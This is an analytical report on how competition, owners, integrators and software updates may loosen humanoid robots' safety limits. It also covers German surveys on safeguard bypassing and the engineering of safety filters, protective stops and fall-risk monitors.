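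A careful maker loses sales only if customers notice that its limits reduce the work its robots do, its rivals don't have to meet the same limits, and the cost of injuries, including damages and insurance, is small compared with the gain from looser limits. Where a robot rarely meets people, even a strict limit barely reduces its output, because the limit seldom takes effect. The pressure to loosen limits is greatest in busy places, where looser limits are also most dangerous.

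Trade rules may weaken the competition too. TechRepublic reports that new American restrictions generally deny new foreign-made advanced robots the authorisation needed for import or sale, although models already authorised can stay on the market and conditional approvals are possible. Agility and 1X may therefore face less pressure from cheap Chinese rivals in the United States than worldwide sales would suggest. They would still compete with each other, and with Figure and Tesla.

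### Who buys humanoids now

Chinese companies make nearly all the humanoids sold today. The usual figure of 95% comes from the market research firm IDC and covers the first half of 2026 (Koetsier, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, 2026). Stanciuc, in *China now builds almost every humanoid robot shipped worldwide* (2026), and other writers in August used 97%, which matches an estimate by a smaller firm, Smart Analytics Global. A third firm, Counterpoint Research, published its own count in *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026).

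| First half of 2026 | IDC, via Koetsier | Counterpoint Research | Smart Analytics Global, via TechRepublic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids shipped | nearly 25,000 | over 22,000 | about 19,100 |
| AgiBot | over 8,600 | about 9,700 | about 8,400 |
| Unitree | about 5,000 | over 7,000 | about 5,900 |
| Share of Chinese makers | 95% | at least 86% (the top five alone) | over 97% |

The estimates agree on the leaders but agree closely on little else. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, report a Chinese industry committee's count far higher than any of the three estimates. The firms may disagree about whether a wheeled robot with two arms is a humanoid. For all of 2026, Counterpoint expects shipments of more than 50,000 and Smart Analytics Global expects nearly 60,000, both well below the 82,000 that Rachman and colleagues projected.

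The numbers fall sharply below the two leaders. Counterpoint puts Galbot at just over 1,100 robots for the half-year, UBTECH at about 1,000 and Leju at 650. All three companies are Chinese.

Most of these robots also stay in China. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) presents IDC's 77.9% as the share that China shipped, but that figure matches the 78% that Koetsier gives for Chinese customers, so it is almost certainly the share bought in China. The strict view relies on the caution of American and German safety managers, who have had little part in this market so far.

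Stanciuc describes Chinese makers as relentlessly cutting costs to reach the price at which they expect mass adoption, but average prices are a poor guide to how hard they are competing. By IDC's figures, the average humanoid cost around $37,000 in the first half of 2025 and just under $30,000 a year later, which seems to support the competition argument. But CGTN (2026) gives IDC's totals for the whole of 2025 as about 18,000 robots and $440 million, or roughly $24,000 each. On those numbers the average rose again in early 2026, perhaps because customers bought more full-size robots and fewer small ones.

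Few buyers want a robot for ordinary work among people. IDC found that about 69% of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres, down from 83.8% a year earlier. Counterpoint found a similar pattern, with more than 60% going to entertainment, research and the production of training data, about 19% to service and guidance, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses. That leaves at most 3% for everything else, including homes.

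Smart Analytics Global reached a very different result, with more than 70% of robots going to industrial and commercial uses. It may count a robot that dances at a paid event as commercial, which would explain much of the gap. AgiBot's small X series is popular with Chinese firms that rent out robots for performances. Counterpoint's categories are more useful here, because a dancing robot and a robot loading a machine need very different limits. Smart Analytics Global doesn't expect general-purpose household humanoids to reach a meaningful mass market within five years.

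### Unitree and the cheap humanoid

Unitree is the obvious company to watch if low prices lead to loose limits. It launched the G1 in May 2024 at $16,000, a little over half of today's average price, and the R1 in July 2025 at $5,900. Counterpoint Research credits the G1 with most of Unitree's humanoid shipments in early 2026 and says its strength is in research and education. Unitree began taking share subscriptions in August 2026, according to People's Daily Online's *China takes 97% of H1 global humanoid robot shipments* (2026), and has since listed in Shanghai. It now has public shareholders who will want its humanoid sales to grow.

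Unitree's advice puts much of the responsibility for safety on the user. On the G1's product page, the company warns that the robot is extremely powerful and asks people to keep a sufficient distance from it. It also urges individual buyers to understand the limits of humanoids before ordering one and asks them not to make dangerous modifications. Unitree doesn't specify a safe distance, and it leaves the person rather than the robot to judge it, which a small child can't do.

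The G1's main means of stopping is similar. Its handheld remote has a damping command, which makes the joints resist movement so that the robot sinks to the ground. This is useful when a trained operator is watching, but it is not a protective stop, because the robot doesn't trigger it when it detects a person. In the clip of the G1 that kicked a man, the man was operating the robot himself and had no time to press anything.

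By these measures, Unitree's default is permissive, but its robots are also small. The G1 weighs about 35 kg and is around 1.3 metres tall, and the R1 weighs about 25 kg. If the G1's centre of mass drops half a metre in a fall, it releases about 170 joules. Digit 5 would release about six times as much. Makers use smaller motors and less metal to keep prices low, so the cheapest humanoids may do less damage than expensive ones even with more permissive software. This protection disappears if makers start competing to sell larger machines that can lift useful loads.

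### What laboratories want from a robot

Present sales may be a poor guide to the robots that factories and families will get. A researcher who buys a humanoid to test a new walking method has to send commands directly to its joints, including ones that no maker anticipated, so a filter that blocked unusual movements would block the experiment. Zhang, in *IDC报告:2025年全球人形机器人出货量激增508%,智元领跑五大应用场景*, notes that AgiBot offers an open software development kit, a set of tools for programming the robot, which research customers use to test their algorithms. Laboratories can also hang the robot from a frame and keep visitors out. An open robot with few built-in limits is a sensible purchase for them, but selling one to a laboratory doesn't show that a maker would sell the same robot to a family.

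Makers can separate the two kinds of customer. Unitree sells a basic G1 that owners can't program and an education version that they can. The basic model therefore has stricter limits on who can change its behaviour, but not necessarily on how fast it moves near people. Unitree may also lock the basic model mainly to charge universities more.

The reply is less convincing where makers sell one design to everybody. According to Counterpoint Research, AgiBot has derived versions of its X2 for entertainment, reception work, research and data production. Writing and testing separate limits for each version would cost money, so a company competing on price has a reason to reuse existing limits. A default that suits a laboratory could then end up in a shop, where nobody has a frame or a remote control.

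The service robots that make up 19% of Counterpoint's total are therefore a better test of the competition argument than the research machines. There are more than 4,000 of them in half a year, in places such as shops, where untrained customers may come close. Stanciuc reports that the carmaker BYD plans to put a humanoid in its showrooms. If makers ship these robots with just a warning to stand back, competition will have produced much the result that this side predicts. The permissive laboratory models will look like an exception if the service robots instead come with a measured separation distance and a protective stop that staff can't switch off.

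## Loosening after delivery by owners, integrators and makers' updates

A robot can leave the factory with strict limits and be working under loose ones a year later. People who expect this think the other two camps focus too much on the settings at delivery. The maker sets the limits before it has seen the site. Users then have to wait every time a limit takes effect, but they can't see the injuries it prevents. If they can relax the limit, or persuade the maker to do it, many eventually will.

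General-purpose humanoids have worked near people too briefly to show whether their safety settings are loosened after delivery. There is fairly good evidence that this happens with guarded machines, which factories have run for decades.

### Guards on ordinary machines

*Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) is the main study, and came from the HVBG, then the federation of Germany's industrial accident insurers. It uses 940 questionnaires collected in 2004, mostly about metalworking firms. About 65% of the respondents were insurers' inspectors or firms' own safety specialists, and the rest were people attending training courses. On average, respondents estimated that just under 37% of the protective devices on machines were bypassed, permanently or some of the time. The firms' safety specialists gave a lower estimate of just under a third.

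These figures are opinions rather than counts. The researchers considered inspecting every firm but decided that visiting about 133,000 of them would occupy the inspectors for years. They also asked an open question about motives, and 43% of the answers were about time: working faster (22%), pressure of time or output (14%) and higher production (7%).

A second questionnaire covered 202 machines on which inspectors had found a bypassed safeguard or heard about one from staff. Because it included only such machines, it can't be used to estimate how common bypassing is. Most of the machines were less than ten years old, and in almost 60% of cases the firm tolerated the bypass. On a scale from 1 to 6, operators rated the danger at 2.5 on average and inspectors at 4.2. Apfeld and colleagues attribute the gap to habit, since someone who has worked a thousand times without an accident comes to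 believe that accidents don't happen. When workers had bypassed a guard for a special task, they left it bypassed during normal operation in 69% of cases.

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a later survey with a broader sample. IFA, the German accident insurers' research institute, surveyed 839 people between 2020 and 2022. Respondents estimated that safeguards were bypassed on 27.2% of machines, 17.2% temporarily and 10% permanently.

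The two surveys' figures, 37% and 27%, are not directly comparable, because the first survey asked about devices in metalworking and the second about machines in every industry. In wood and metal firms, the later figure was 39.6%, although 57.3% of respondents thought tampering had declined over ten years. IFA recruited respondents through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media, which probably attracted people already worried about the subject. *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Otto, 2022), an information sheet on the newer survey, still describes the 2006 study as the only systematic investigation. There is less evidence from other countries, but the International Social Security Association (ISSA) reports that Swiss as well as German insurers made enquiries and found tampering to be widespread.

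Managers seem to have a large influence on bypassing. Just over half of DGUV's respondents knew of a case in which a superior was aware of the bypass. Where managers tolerated the practice, respondents estimated that 33% of machines were affected, against 22.9% elsewhere. These respondents were also about twice as likely to report an accident caused by bypassing. Some of the difference in accident reports may arise because safety officers who know what their managers tolerate probably also hear about more of the accidents.

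### What carries over to humanoids

The motive carries over to humanoids almost unchanged, as does the habit of mind that Apfeld and colleagues describe, and the occasions probably do too. DGUV's respondents most often named fault-finding (63.3%), set-up (52.1%) and repair (51.1%) as the tasks for which people bypass safeguards. A new humanoid fleet will need a lot of all three. Someone has to pick up dropped bins, help the robot after a fall and stand close by while it learns a new job, so people will often be nearest to the robot when they have the most reason to want its limits loosened.

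About 45% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently bypass movable guards such as interlocked doors, but only 15% said so of devices such as light barriers and pressure-sensitive mats. DGUV says this is because these devices get in the way less. A humanoid that stops when it detects a person relies on a similar kind of protection, so its users may be less inclined to bypass it. However, a humanoid outside a fence may meet people all day, whereas a light barrier covers one opening that a worker crosses now and then. If the humanoid stops each time, its users may come to find the stops as much of a nuisance as press operators find an awkward door.

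The guards in these surveys were mostly physical, whereas most humanoid limits are in software. An inspector can often see that a guard is missing, but can't see from outside that someone has changed a distance setting from two metres to one. Apfeld and colleagues suspected that their sample contained too many visible bypasses and too few in software. An update can also change every robot of a model overnight, while a bypassed door affects one machine. But unlike a bolt, software can block changes from anyone without authority and record each attempt.

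The person at risk may also be different. At a lathe it is usually the operator, who in most cases knows about the bypass. A humanoid walks up to people who had no part in the decision, and in a home they may be small children. Neither German survey covered homes, and their percentages should not be applied to families, who have neither a safety inspector to discourage a bypass nor a production target to encourage one.

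### Owners and developer access

Owners have the simplest motive for loosening the safety defaults, which is that a slow robot keeps them waiting. How much they can change depends on the edition they bought. A consumer robot may offer a few settings in an app, whereas a developer edition runs the owner's own programs.

The programmable edition of Unitree's G1, the G1 EDU, is also stronger than the basic one, so the version that owners can change most can also hit harder. Its knees produce up to 120 newton-metres of torque instead of 90, and each arm can hold about 3 kg instead of 2. The basic G1 starts at $13,500, while MIT lists a quote of $60,000 for the G1 EDU it bought in December 2025, although that robot had dexterous hands and came with a frame to hang it from. Few families would pay that much to avoid a speed limit, but a firm that rents out robots for events might.

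A manufacturer can let developers program a robot without letting them change its safety limits. AgiBot's *Boundaries & Disclaimer for Secondary Development*, part of the developer manual for its X2 humanoid, allows developers to add features, preferably as separate programs. They may not use the computer that controls the robot's motion, alter built-in algorithm parameters or connect to the power system without authorisation. AgiBot also warns that badly timed programs can disturb motion control enough to make the robot fall, so a developer can create a hazard without changing any safety limit.

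Developers who do what AgiBot's manual prohibits lose support and warranty cover for the resulting damage. That may deter a university with a new robot, but it means little to someone who bought an old one second-hand. The manual does not state whether the robot would stop them. Unitree similarly prohibits unauthorised modification of its robot dogs, and a disclaimer from the reseller Legit makes users of Unitree's humanoids fully responsible for how the robots are used. An owner who makes a large enough change may also legally become the robot's manufacturer.

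The record left when an owner loosens a robot's safety settings depends on how they do it. A change made in an app can create a dated entry on the maker's servers, but a program running on the robot itself may leave only the records its author chose to keep.

NEO is the first humanoid many families will be able to order. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) restrict it to personal use at home and forbid resale, but don't cover safety settings, modifications or updates. 1X presents its full terms of sale only at purchase, so a customer who has paid a deposit may not yet know who will control the robot's safety limits.

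### Integrators and the settings for a site

An integrator has good reason to change a robot's limits, because the maker can't know where a site's blind corners and lunch tables are. The integrator decides where the robot may go, how fast it may move in each area and how much distance it must keep, ideally after a risk assessment. But the integrator also has an incentive to loosen these limits too far, because customers commonly accept an installation once it reaches the output agreed in the contract. The integrator then moves on to the next site, while the customer's workers continue to work around the robot.

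Makers can leave much of the safety work until after delivery. The clearest published example is Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, which isn't a humanoid but has to balance like one. Under the December 2025 version of the company's *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020), European and British customers buy Spot's arm as "partly completed machinery" and agree to assess it for their own application before putting it into service. The arm's safety around people then depends heavily on whoever does the assessment.

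Both German surveys asked about machine makers' own installers but not about independent integrators, who do similar work under similar pressure. The maker's service or installation staff had shown the customer ways to bypass a safeguard on 19 of the 202 machines that Apfeld and colleagues studied, and in ten cases the means to do it came with the machine. In the later survey, 21.3% of respondents had seen a manufacturer's employees bypass safeguards themselves, most often during installation, test runs and commissioning. DGUV points out that the customer's workers may take this as encouragement.

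Integrators should leave the best records, with a risk assessment, a commissioning report and a saved copy of the settings. But these records go out of date quickly. If the customer moves a row of shelves or gives the robot a different job, the settings may still match a risk assessment that no longer describes the site or the job.

### Makers and remote updates

Makers have the widest access because they can change every connected robot at once. Some have also promised customers that their robots will keep improving. 1X says NEO will "grow in abilities with every software update", according to The Robot Report. If an update relaxed NEO's ban on hot, heavy or sharp objects so that it could cook, 1X could truthfully call this a new ability. Unitree advertises over-the-air updates for both versions of the G1 but doesn't say on its product page whether they can change limits on speed or force.

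Tesla has already relaxed a driving rule by software update. In 2020 it gave some drivers testing its driver-assistance software a setting that let the car roll slowly through certain stop signs on public roads, because many human drivers do the same. American regulators objected, and in early 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars and removed the setting with another update. The recall worked because the regulator had the power to demand it and could cite a fairly clear law.

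Updates can also tighten limits faster than any other method. After an accident, a maker could halve the top speed of a whole fleet in a day, while a builder of older machines would have to write to customers and rely on them to make the change. Some makers reserve a right to act quickly. Boston Dynamics' *Orbit Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2024), which cover its robot-management software, allow the company to update the cloud version to address a severe bug or vulnerability.

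When a maker loosens safety settings through updates, it could leave the most complete record of the change, because every update has a version number and a date. But the maker holds that record, and a customer who notices that the robot now comes closer than it did in spring may find only "improved navigation" in the release notes. Pressure on a maker to loosen safety measures can also start before delivery, as it did at Figure if Gruendel's allegations are true.

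### Leases, locks and logs

Contracts and technical locks determine whether the owner, integrator or maker can loosen a robot's safety defaults alone. Boston Dynamics both sells and leases Spot, so its sale and lease terms can be compared directly. The lease conditions appear in both the 2023 and December 2025 versions of its *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease*.

| | Sold Spot | Leased Spot |
|---|---|---|
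| Who owns the robot | The customer | Boston Dynamics |
| Who owns the software | Boston Dynamics and its licensors | Boston Dynamics and its licensors |
| Inspection by the maker | Not among the buyer's listed duties | On ten days' written notice |
| Unauthorised alteration | Voids the warranty | Breaches the lease |
| Maker's strongest remedy | Disabling the robot, for certain misuses | Cancelling the lease and taking the robot back |

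The last row refers to a specific list of misuses. Boston Dynamics may disable a sold Spot if the customer uses it to harm or intimidate, as a weapon, for an illegal or "ultra-hazardous" purpose, or for unstructured use in a home. It may also do so if a university that bought the robot at a discount uses it for non-academic work. Loosening a safety limit is not on the list by itself. A buyer who does it mainly risks losing the warranty, while a customer who leases risks losing the robot. The lease also lets Boston Dynamics act on credible information that the customer intends to break an important term.

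Leasing therefore gives a maker much more control over its customers without giving anyone more control over the maker. It may even make the maker less willing to keep its safety settings strict. Customers who have bought 150 robots are stuck with them, but customers who lease can threaten to return the robots at the end of the contract unless the machines stop less often. The maker then risks losing revenue because of its own caution, and it has the access needed to loosen the settings.

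1X will offer NEO both for sale and by subscription. It gives buyers priority delivery in 2026 and plans to ship subscribers' robots later. If its contracts resemble Boston Dynamics', 1X will have less control over the first families to live with NEO than over later subscribers.

A technical lock works whether or not anyone reads the contract. If a speed cap is an ordinary software parameter, anyone with the right login can change it, perhaps while fixing something else. If the cap sits in a safety-rated controller, changing it normally needs separate authorisation. Industrial safety controllers also commonly compute a checksum, a short code that changes when the settings do. An inspector can compare this code with the one in the commissioning report and see within a minute whether anyone has altered the limits since, but not whether the original limits were sensible.

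This protection covers only the limits inside the controller. Task rules, such as NEO's ban on sharp objects, act partly in the learned layers, where a maker could change behaviour by retraining a network without editing any number marked as a limit. A checksum would show that the network had changed, but it would show the same after every update, including harmless ones.

A robot that accepts only digitally signed updates will reject software that doesn't come from the maker. This protects against changes by owners and thieves but doesn't restrict the maker. To restrict the maker, someone outside the company needs to see the logs. The Spot sale terms give Boston Dynamics access to the robot's performance data for support and product improvement, but the log clause gives no matching right to the customer or an inspector. A useful log would record each limit, its old and new values, the date,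 the person who approved the change and the reason. It would also be stored where the people who approve changes couldn't edit it.

### Relaxing a limit for good reasons

A strong counterargument is that engineers routinely start with a cautious limit and relax it as they learn more. A maker that has never run its robot in a hospital stockroom has to guess how much room the robot needs, and a responsible guess will be too generous. Agility Robotics expects the experience from each new kind of site to support its next round of safety work. A limit that stayed the same for ten years would most likely mean that nobody had looked at the data.

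The German evidence supports part of this reply. Of the machines whose guards workers had bypassed for automatic running or set-up, 30 to 40% offered no safe way to do the job with the guard in place. Hofmann's *Playing Dangerously with Fire* (2022) attributes most tampering to protective designs that don't fit the work. A planned mode with looser limits and some substitute protection is usually better than whatever a worker improvises. The French safety institute INRS has published a guide to such modes, *Sécurité des machines* (2015). A humanoid with excessively strict limits could be more dangerous than one with moderate limits if its owner gets frustrated and bypasses them all.

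So a relaxed limit isn't by itself evidence of erosion. But makers will be tempted to justify relaxing a limit by citing a safe record under the old one, which is weaker evidence than it seems. A robot arm moving at 1 metre a second has 16 times the kinetic energy it has at 0.25 metres a second, so a year without injuries at the lower speed is mostly evidence about the lower speed. Total hours can also mislead. If a fleet works 100,000 hours without hurting anyone, but people are within reach for only 2% of that time, only 2,000 of those hours are relevant. By the same statistical rule that applied to Digit's record, the true rate could still be as high as one injury in about 670 hours of close work.

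Better evidence would come from a test that the maker wrote down before seeing the results. The maker would specify which limit might change, how many hours near people it needs first and how many near misses would rule out the change. It would then try the new setting on a few robots with some other protection in place, such as a trained person holding a stop button. Agility Robotics partly meets this standard, since it wants makers to measure how their AI safety functions fail and to monitor deployed robots for conditions that nobody anticipated. Its account doesn't specify how much evidence it would need before relaxing a limit or who would approve the change.

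The timing of changes would also help show why limits were loosened. Loosening based on honest engineering should come soon after an assessment finishes, while loosening under pressure would follow soon after complaints, missed output targets or contract renewals.

The direction of the changes may be the best sign of whether a maker is learning from experience. Operating near people should produce some unpleasant surprises, so a maker that learns from them will tighten some limits as well as loosen others. If all 30 changes in a fleet's history let the robot move faster, get closer to people or use more force, then either the first limits were far too strict across the board or nobody was looking for reasons to tighten them. Temporary changes provide a similar check, because a limit that an engineer relaxed for a repair should be back in force the next morning.

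Before shipping a robot, makers could also estimate how tempted users will be to bypass its safeguards. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* describes trials of a method for estimating how likely workers are to bypass a machine's guards, with the workers taking part. The researchers chose companies that had volunteered and were keen to answer honestly, so the method may work less well in firms that tolerate bypassing. Makers of humanoids could still use it to identify the safety stop that users will hate most while there is time to redesign it.

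All of these checks except the last need a dated history of the robot's limits. Unitree doesn't promise customers one on its product page, nor does AgiBot in its rules for developers or 1X in its pre-order terms.

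## Whether a filter can bound a language-driven planner and leave a useful robot

The more a robot's safety limits reduce the work it can do, the harder competitors and users will push to loosen them. If a safety filter could prevent injuries while barely slowing the robot, makers would have little reason to ship it with permissive defaults, and owners would have little reason to tamper with the filter. Engineers can get close to that for some hazards. For example, a limit on how fast a robot approaches a person can be written in one line of mathematics and barely slows the robot in a quiet building. Limiting the harm from a fall is much harder, and caps on speed and force can't prevent hazards such as the robot running a bath that is too hot.

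### The closest safe command

One common design of safety filter passes on the planner's command unchanged if it is safe, and otherwise replaces it with the nearest command that is. Engineers start by choosing a safety function, h, which is positive while the robot is within a limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. Many times a second, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u_ref‖² over the commands u that the robot can carry out, subject to dh/dt + αh ≥ 0

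Here u_ref is the command from the layers above, u is the command the filter sends on, and α is a positive number the engineers choose. This design is called a control barrier function filter. *Not an Accident* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as one of a family and gives it with the sign of h reversed.

The condition lets h shrink no faster than α times its current value. If α is 1 per second, a robot 1 metre from its limit may approach it at up to 1 metre per second, but at 10 centimetres it may approach at no more than 10 centimetres per second. A robot that obeys the condition slows down as it nears the limit and never crosses it, because h stays at or above h(0)e^(−αt), which never reaches zero.

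Suppose a robot walks straight towards a person who is standing still. Let d be the distance between them and d_min the smallest distance allowed, so that h = d − d_min. If the robot approaches at speed v, the distance shrinks at v, and the condition becomes:

v ≤ α(d − d_min)

With α at 1 per second, d at 1.5 metres and d_min at 0.5 metres, the cap is 1.0 metre per second. If the planner requests 1.4 metres per second, the filter reduces it to 1.0. If the maker had set d_min to 1.0 metre, the filter would reduce the same request to 0.5. With d at 3 metres, neither setting would change the request.

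The filter applies the same speed cap whatever led the planner to command 1.4 metres a second, whether a misheard request or a user's trick. This is the main attraction of a filter, because engineers can state a limit for the whole robot without being able to predict everything the learned planner above it will do.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the numbers in the formula. If the robot may overestimate the distance by 20 centimetres, engineers have to subtract that from d, which lowers the cap in the first example from 1.0 to 0.8 metres a second. If the cameras miss the person altogether, the robot has no value of d to put into the formula.

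The value of α also has to suit the robot's body. A robot that approaches as fast as the condition allows has to brake at α times its speed. At 1 metre per second, that is a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared when α is 1, and twice as much when α is 2. A maker might prefer the larger value because it lets the robot keep up its speed for longer. But if the robot's legs can't brake that hard, it can't meet the condition, and the filter won't provide the intended safety.

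Sometimes no safe command exists. Suppose the person in the first example starts walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second. The distance now shrinks at v + 1.6, so the cap becomes 1.0 − 1.6 = −0.6, and the robot has to back away at 0.6 metres a second. If a wall is behind it, no command satisfies the condition. Bao and colleagues note that this problem is more likely with humanoids, because they have many moving parts and work in cluttered places.

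Some filters handle such cases by letting the robot break a limit but penalizing the violation. Engineers add a quantity called slack, the amount by which a command falls short of the condition, and a weight that sets how strongly the filter avoids it. A larger weight reduces violations but makes the robot follow the planner less closely. Two robots with the same advertised minimum distance could therefore behave quite differently in a crowded room, and a buyer would need to know their weights to tell them apart.

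Bao and colleagues also found that the correct filter settings depend on the task and the place, so factory settings can fail after delivery. The risk is greatest in homes, where no integrator adjusts the settings.

### What distance costs

How much clear space a robot needs depends largely on how quickly it can brake. Suppose a person and a robot walk toward each other, the person at 1.6 metres a second and the robot at 1.0, and the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes uniformly over 1.0 second. The gap between them shrinks by 0.26 metres before the robot starts braking. While it brakes, the person covers 1.6 metres and the robot another 0.5, so the robot needs about 2.36 metres of clear space before any margin for sensor error. If it could brake in 0.5 seconds, it would need 1.31 metres.

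The table below extends this calculation to a slower robot, with the person's walking speed and the reaction time unchanged. The last column gives the area of a circle with that radius around the robot.

| Robot's speed | Braking time | Distance needed | Floor area to keep clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 1.0 s | 2.36 m | 17.5 m² |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.5 s | 1.31 m | 5.4 m² |
| 0.25 m/s | 1.0 s | 1.91 m | 11.5 m² |
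| 0.25 m/s | 0.3 s | 0.70 m | 1.6 m² |

With the first set of numbers, a robot in the middle of a kitchen three metres by four would have to stop for almost anyone who came in. Slowing the robot down helps only a little, because most of the required distance comes from the person's walking. Moving at a quarter of the speed would shorten that distance by only 0.45 metres if the robot still needed a full second to stop. The distance shrinks much more if the braking time falls too. A slow robot on wheels can stop almost at once, but a robot on legs may have to finish its step.

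Stops also take up working time. A robot that stops for 15 seconds whenever it meets someone would lose 25% of its working time in an aisle where that happens 60 times an hour, and 2.5% where it happens six times an hour. The length of each stop matters as much as the number of stops, and restarting may take longer than stopping. Digit 5 sometimes sits down when it detects a person and must stand up again before it can continue.

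A warehouse manager and a parent could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same setting. Makers should probably focus their engineering effort on making robots stop sooner, since a robot that does can be just as safe with a much smaller clear area.

### Falling as a hazard

The dangers discussed so far come from movements that the planner requests. When a robot falls, gravity moves it, so a filter on the planner's commands can only try to keep the robot out of positions from which it might topple.

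A fall that lowers the centre of mass by 0.8 metres releases about 1,010 joules for the 129 kg Digit 5 and about 235 joules for the 30 kg NEO. Digit 5 has only about 65 joules of kinetic energy when it walks at 1 metre a second, so even a very strict cap on walking speed leaves most of the energy that could hurt someone. If a rigid robot 1.81 metres tall pivoted at its feet and toppled, its head would reach the floor at about 7 metres a second, however slowly the robot had been walking.

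*Toward Machine Risk Perception* (Wen, 2026) collected 126 hazardous events involving humanoids from 48 research papers, 15 industrial reports and 63 online videos. The most common kind was a fall onto a person, with 18 events (14.3%), followed by a blow from the arm or torso (11.9%). Six events involved a robot that stopped or restarted badly. These shares are not injury rates, because nobody knows how many hours the robots ran without incident, and videos of robots falling are more popular than videos of robots staying upright.

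Wen's timings may be more useful than the shares. In about 73% of the events, two or more warning signs, such as a slipping foot and a sudden twist of the torso, overlapped within 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. A robot that needs a second to stop has to begin stopping almost as soon as the signs appear.

### Stopping a walking robot

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens, 2026) examines how much of a humanoid's protective stop can already be rated by established methods. The researchers built a small work cell around a Unitree G1 EDU, which carried a one-inch cube between two stations along a conveyor in a 3 by 1.5 metre space. The conveyor closed off most of the cell, and a light curtain guarded the open side. When someone crossed the curtain or pressed the emergency stop, a safety-rated controller outside the robot sent it a stop command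 by radio. Software on the robot then made its walking policy bring it to a halt and keep it standing.

Engineers can estimate the rate of dangerous failures for every part of the system up to the radio message. For comparison, Ding and colleagues used a Siemens emergency stop for ordinary machinery, which has about seven dangerous failures per billion hours, including failures of the two switches that cut the power. The G1 cell has no such switches because the robot would fall without power, so a safe stop depends on the walking policy, whose failure rate nobody has established. The computer on the robot that receives the stop command isn't safety-rated either. They call the problem the fail-passive gap and claim no rating for the complete system.

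The electronics accounted for little of the stopping time. The light curtain responds in 11 milliseconds, and the radio link typically added 30 to 39. The robot then needed 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop. The researchers put the worst case for the whole chain at about 1.1 seconds. It would be nearer 1.3 seconds if the radio link took the full 192 milliseconds allowed before the system treats the connection as lost.

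ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safeguards, converts this time into a distance with the formula S = KT + C. K is the person's approach speed, T is the time the system takes to stop, and C allows for how far a hand can pass through the curtain before the curtain detects it. At 1.6 metres a second and 1.1 seconds, KT alone is 1.76 metres, which is more than the width of the cell. If the robot may also be walking towards the curtain, the distance must be greater still.

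A walking robot can slow down quickly when both feet are on the ground. In the middle of a step, it usually has to put the raised foot down in the right place first, which sets a minimum stopping time that a faster computer can't remove. If it stops too abruptly, it may lose its balance and fall, which the protective stop was meant to prevent. Engineers therefore have to look for the fastest stop from which the robot can still recover.

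The study's completed experiment tested what happens when the robot loses contact with the safety controller. The researchers cut the connection in four ways, such as switching off the wireless access point and disconnecting an antenna, three times each. The G1 came to a stable stand within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials, a clear improvement on the early Digit, which fell when it lost contact with its outside controller. But with only 12 trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 22% per stop, at 95% confidence. The G1 is also small and was carrying almost nothing, so a 129 kg robot with a full bin might behave differently.

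Ding and colleagues left two measurements to later work: the stopping distance at different speeds and the number of unnecessary stops. Without the second, nobody can say how much the system would reduce the robot's working time. The reduction may be large, because after every stop an operator has to deal with the cause and confirm on a screen that the robot may move again, which would probably take more than fifteen seconds.

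### Predicting whether a stop will work

If a robot can stop safely only from some positions, it could continuously check whether it is in one of them. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to do this in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*. The network estimates the probability that a stop begun now would bring the robot to a stable standing pose within a set time, without the robot falling, hitting anything or bending a joint too far. When the estimate gets too low, the robot can stop while stopping is still possible. Three of the Siemens researchers worked on both studies.

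The researchers recorded a G1 as it took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it elsewhere and released it. They replayed moments from the recordings in a simulator, triggered a stop from each one and noted whether it succeeded. They used a simulator because trying thousands of stops on a real robot would be slow and would probably damage it. They needed over 40% less data for similar accuracy when they concentrated on the kinds of moment the network had misjudged.

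In a typical unsafe stop in simulation, the robot's legs were still and its upper body hit something as it moved into the stopping pose. Fewer than half of the unsafe stops were falls. The risk was highest while the robot was picking up or putting down the object, though people might assume a robot is safest when it is standing in one place.

The researchers could make the network more or less cautious by changing one threshold. The table shows three of the settings they tried in simulation and the result on the real robot.

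| Test | Safe moments classified correctly | Unsafe moments classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, most cautious setting | 62.1% | 99.4% |
| Simulation, middle setting | 93.6% | 94.1% |
| Simulation, least cautious setting | 98.9% | 81.5% |
| Real G1, five new runs | 70.0% | 94.1% |

On the real robot, the network missed about 6% of the moments when a stop would have failed, and gave a false alarm in 30% of the safe ones. A robot that halted at every false alarm would get very little done. Requiring several alarms in a row would help, but would use up some of the time in which a stop still works.

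In simulation, the network's accuracy on unsafe moments fell from 88.8% to 74.7% when the floor had more grip than usual, because the robot tended to tip over its own feet as it braked. Many homes have both smooth tiles and carpet, so a threshold that suits the kitchen may be wrong for the bedroom.

Sun and colleagues argue that accuracy above 99% satisfies SIL 2, which is too generous. IEC 61508 does define SIL 2 as failing less than once in every 100 demands, but only for protection that people need no more than about once a year. A walking robot would rely on the monitor all day, and for continuous use SIL 2 means less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. The 99.4% figure also came from simulation, at a setting that misclassified 38% of safe moments. Ding and colleagues conclude more cautiously that the same monitor can reduce the risk but can't by itself support certification.

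### Harm that depends on meaning

Even a robot that never fell and always stopped in time could do serious harm within every limit on speed, force and distance. Rachman and colleagues imagine a request for a "nice and toasty" bath in a care home in 2036. The robot would turn a tap slowly, with a light grip, perhaps with nobody else in the room. The water could still scald the resident, depending on its temperature and whether the resident can feel the heat and climb out. A robot would also make the same movements whether it was delivering the right medicine or the wrong one.

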